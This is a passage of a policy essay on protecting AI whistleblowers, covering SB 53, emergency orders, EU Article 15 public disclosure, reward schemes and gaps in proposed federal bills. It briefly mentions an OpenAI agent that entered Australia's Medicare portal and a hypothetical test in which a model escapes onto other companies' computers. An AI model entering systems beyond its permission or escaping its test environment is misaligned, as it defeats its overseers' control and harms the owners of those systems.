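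One proposal is to make more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. In the findings that open *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this statement imposes no duty. If the Legislature made it binding, an employee who showed that managers had ignored a known flaw in a test environment would be reporting a violation, and the Attorney General could take the developer to court. A judge would then have to decide what due care means for a kind of test that few people have run.

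The other way to make government act on a report is a short emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would reserve such orders for imminent catastrophes. A milder version could let an agency delay a test for ten days if it explained in writing that it had found a specific and substantial danger. The order could be appealed quickly to a judge. This version would cover the engineer's case without requiring her to predict a billion dollars in damage.

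The main risk is that officials would stop many harmless projects. Suppose that 5 of every 100 reports describe a real and serious danger, and that expert reviewers confirm 80 per cent of these but wrongly confirm 10 per cent of the other 95. They would confirm 4 real dangers and 9 or 10 false alarms, so an agency that acted after one review would be wrong about seven times in ten. If a second team, equally accurate and fully independent, had to agree, about 3 real dangers and 1 false alarm would remain. The agency would then be right about three times in four, but it would miss almost two of the five real dangers.

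These numbers are invented, but they give some reason to match the strength of the order to the strength of the evidence. After one review, an agency might order the company to keep its records, answer questions and wait a few days. A longer halt would need a second opinion. Some companies would still be delayed needlessly, which is easier to justify for ten days than for six months.

### Sharing reports across borders

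The office that receives a report may not be the one with the power to use it. SB 53 does not expressly provide a way for California to pass employees' reports to foreign governments. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Australia, for instance, learned late about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the federal bill to cover violations of state AI laws and naming state regulators and attorneys general among the protected recipients of reports. As drafted, the bill covers breaches of federal law, so it would not protect a researcher who reported only a breach of SB 53's framework rules.

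Congress could copy the SEC's rules for sharing information between governments. The SEC may pass information from a whistleblower to other American authorities and to foreign securities regulators or police if it considers this necessary to protect investors. The American authorities must keep the information confidential, and the foreign ones must give assurances of confidentiality that the SEC finds adequate.

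A whistleblower report about AI may contain more dangerous information than a securities tip, such as a way around a model's safeguards. A foreign government that received the report could exploit this information or fail to protect it from others who would. Agencies could reduce the risk by sharing a short alert instead of the whole file. For example, Australian officials needed to know which system the agent had entered and when, but they did not need OpenAI's test logs.

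Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might turn to the EU's AI Office if the United States has no expert office to receive their reports. That is legally risky. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover disclosures to EU officials, or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

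### Going public under Article 15

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects some people who take their information to the public. For an employee of an AI developer, it works as follows:

1. She has information about a breach of EU law that the directive covers, and reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.
2. She reports the breach to a competent authority, either directly or after trying her company's internal channel. Telling only the company is not enough.
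3. She gives the authority up to three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
4. If the authority has not taken appropriate action by then, she may go public.
5. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
6. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

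The directive does not define "appropriate action". Its preamble links the term to the authority's duty to check the allegation and end any breach, so an authority that investigated properly and found no breach has probably done enough, even if the whistleblower disagrees.

If the engineer worked in Paris and the test were a week away, she could not wait three months. She could argue that an escape onto other companies' computers would cause irreversible damage. But if the Commission is right that the AI Act's rules do not apply during the test phase, she may have no breach to reveal and so not meet the first condition.

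Gitau and colleagues propose similar protection in the US federal bill. An employee could go public if her earlier report had not led to adequate action within a reasonable period, if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. She could not reveal classified information. They present this as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely and their staff could still warn the public.

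Their version would help the engineer more than Article 15, since the bill covers dangers as well as violations. But unlike Article 15, it accepts an earlier report through either internal or external channels, so an employee who had told only her manager could go to a newspaper before any official had a chance to act. Requiring a report to an agency first, except in emergencies, would fix this flaw.

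Ganz and Koch helped write that proposal, but their guide, published the same month, advises against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. For private employees this is largely true. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper. Federal employees have broader rights. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was about to remove marshals from some overnight flights despite a warning of hijackings. After an outcry in Congress, the agency reversed the plan within days, and it later fired him. The Supreme Court did not rule in his favour until 2015.

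### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A newspaper article reaches competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services as well as voters. The EU directive therefore protects a whistleblower only for disclosing information that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. Within that limit, she may disclose trade secrets, but the directive does not override the rules on classified information.

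The test of necessity would work well for many AI warnings. The engineer could say that her company was about to run a dangerous test in an environment that was not isolated, and that managers knew this, without saying where the gap in the isolation was. Security researchers often make a similar compromise by delaying the release of details. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

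The compromise is harder when simply revealing that a danger exists is dangerous. If an employee announces that a released model will explain how to make a nerve agent, she helps malicious users choose a model, even if she withholds the method. The public can do little with the warning except demand action. Such a report should normally go to an agency first, and the law could require this unless the agency had already ignored it. A company has a much weaker claim to secrecy when publication would mainly embarrass it, for example by showing that it skipped a promised safety review.

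### Rewards without a fine

The SEC's reward programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in a successful case, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The law firm Outten & Golden reports that in 2023 one person received a record $279 million over a bribery settlement of about $1 billion with Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. Mondaq's *Whistleblowers Welcomed* puts the programme's totals since 2011 at over $6.3 billion in sanctions and over $2.2 billion in awards. The awards come to more than 30 per cent of the sanctions, probably because the SEC also pays whistleblowers for money that other agencies collect in related cases.

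If California copied the formula, whistleblowers would receive little. The highest penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which does not exceed the threshold, so the whistleblower would get nothing. Two violations at the maximum would bring her between $200,000 and $600,000. Even at the top rate, the state would have to win the maximum penalty for six violations before she received the $1.7 million that Kokotajlo expected to lose. She would also get nothing for a warning that stopped a dangerous but lawful test, because there would be no penalty to share.

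The Justice Department has begun to pay whistleblowers rewards that do not depend on a fine. On 1 October 2026 Colin McDonald, head of its National Fraud Enforcement Division, issued Directive 26-12, *Corporate Enforcement in the Fight Against Fraud*. He ordered the division's leaders to design programmes that give whistleblowers suitable incentives to report fraud, and to be as open as possible about them (Justice Department, 2026). On 20 October the department announced awards of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges. Whistleblowers need not wait for a conviction and can still claim larger rewards later.

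The Justice Department's whistleblower awards do not cover AI safety as such. Its *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page limits them to health care crimes and fraud on programmes run by eight federal departments and agencies. One of these is the Department of War, so a tip that a developer had faked safety tests to win a military contract might qualify. The Justice Department's directive on corporate fraud enforcement tells prosecutors to give great weight to actions that threaten Americans' safety or security, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Issues Memorandum Outlining Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. This affects how they treat companies suspected of fraud, but it does not make an unsafe model a crime. The directive applies only to cases that the Fraud Division supervises, according to Holland & Knight's *DOJ Fraud Division Issues New Corporate Enforcement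 Priorities* (2026).

Still, legislators could adapt the idea of an early, fixed payment. Software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws before anyone exploits them. An AI agency could likewise pay once its experts had confirmed a danger and the company had fixed it. Requiring a confirmed fix would discourage speculative claims. A $30,000 award would not make up for lost shares, but it could cover a lawyer or a few months' rent. A hundred such awards would cost $3 million, which the agency would need to get from the budget or a levy on developers.

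### Gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues find three gaps in the federal whistleblower bills. All three affect who is willing to risk reporting, so closing them would bring agencies more warnings but would not make them act on those warnings.

The bills stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower but do not forbid it to impose one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that sweeping agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees do not know this. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought a record number of cases under its own rule against such agreements, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose copying that rule into the AI bill.

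The bills also don't cover many people who test models but aren't employed by the developer. A company can suspend a researcher's account after she finds something inconvenient. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. That would protect evaluation organisations and their staff, but probably not an academic who tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account.

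The remaining gap is how the law treats equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median total pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The federal bill promises twice the lost pay, but if a court counted only cash, such an engineer would receive 86 to 112 per cent of the pay she had lost, with little or none of the intended bonus. Congress could both say expressly that taking back equity is retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues want, and count equity as back pay, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

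Gitau and colleagues also propose letting foreign employees stay and work while their complaints are pending, because their right to stay in the country may depend on their job. A worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave, but under the bill she might have to wait 180 days before she could sue. They also propose fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $5 million, which is 500 times California's present maximum.

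### Objections to wider reporting rights

Supporters present whistleblower protection as a modest measure. Bullock and Arnold (2025) call it "light-touch" and "innovation-friendly" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill would cover more people than SB 53 and still safeguard companies' legitimate interests. These descriptions fit confidential reports to officials better than they fit emergency orders or protected leaks to newspapers.

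Wider rights would bring in more weak reports and a few malicious ones. The requirement of reasonable belief denies protection to people who invent allegations, and the EU directive obliges member states to penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information. But an employee can reasonably believe something that turns out to be wrong, and her company will still spend time answering her report. The better safeguard is an expert who can quickly dismiss a weak report before the agency demands anything from the company.

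Companies also have reason to worry about agencies' security. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company reports, which traders used to make money. An agency that stored model weights or instructions for evading safeguards would be an even more attractive target. The agency can avoid much of this risk by inspecting sensitive material at the company and keeping only its conclusions. It would seldom need the weights to check whether managers had ignored a warning.

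Colleagues may speak less freely if any of them might write to a regulator. Legal 500's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) predicts that the new payments will send more employees straight to prosecutors. Dey and colleagues found no such shift when rewards for reporting fraud rose, but a safety team depends more on people voicing half-formed doubts than an accounts department does. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting "duty speech", the concerns employees raise as part of their normal work. Otherwise, a company could argue that a tester who reported a flaw to her manager was doing her job, not whistleblowing. With that protection, she would have less reason to go outside the company first.

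None of these measures would make an agency act if its leaders do not want to. The leaders could record a decision to close each file, ignore their experts and leave an emergency power unused. Sending reports to several recipients gives some protection against this, because attorneys general from both parties have pursued OpenAI while Congress has failed to pass a law. But a federal statute that overrode state rules could weaken that protection, and a state cannot use a power that only a federal agency holds. If the agency will not act and states cannot, the employee can still go to Congress or the press, though the federal bill would protect her only if she went to Congress.
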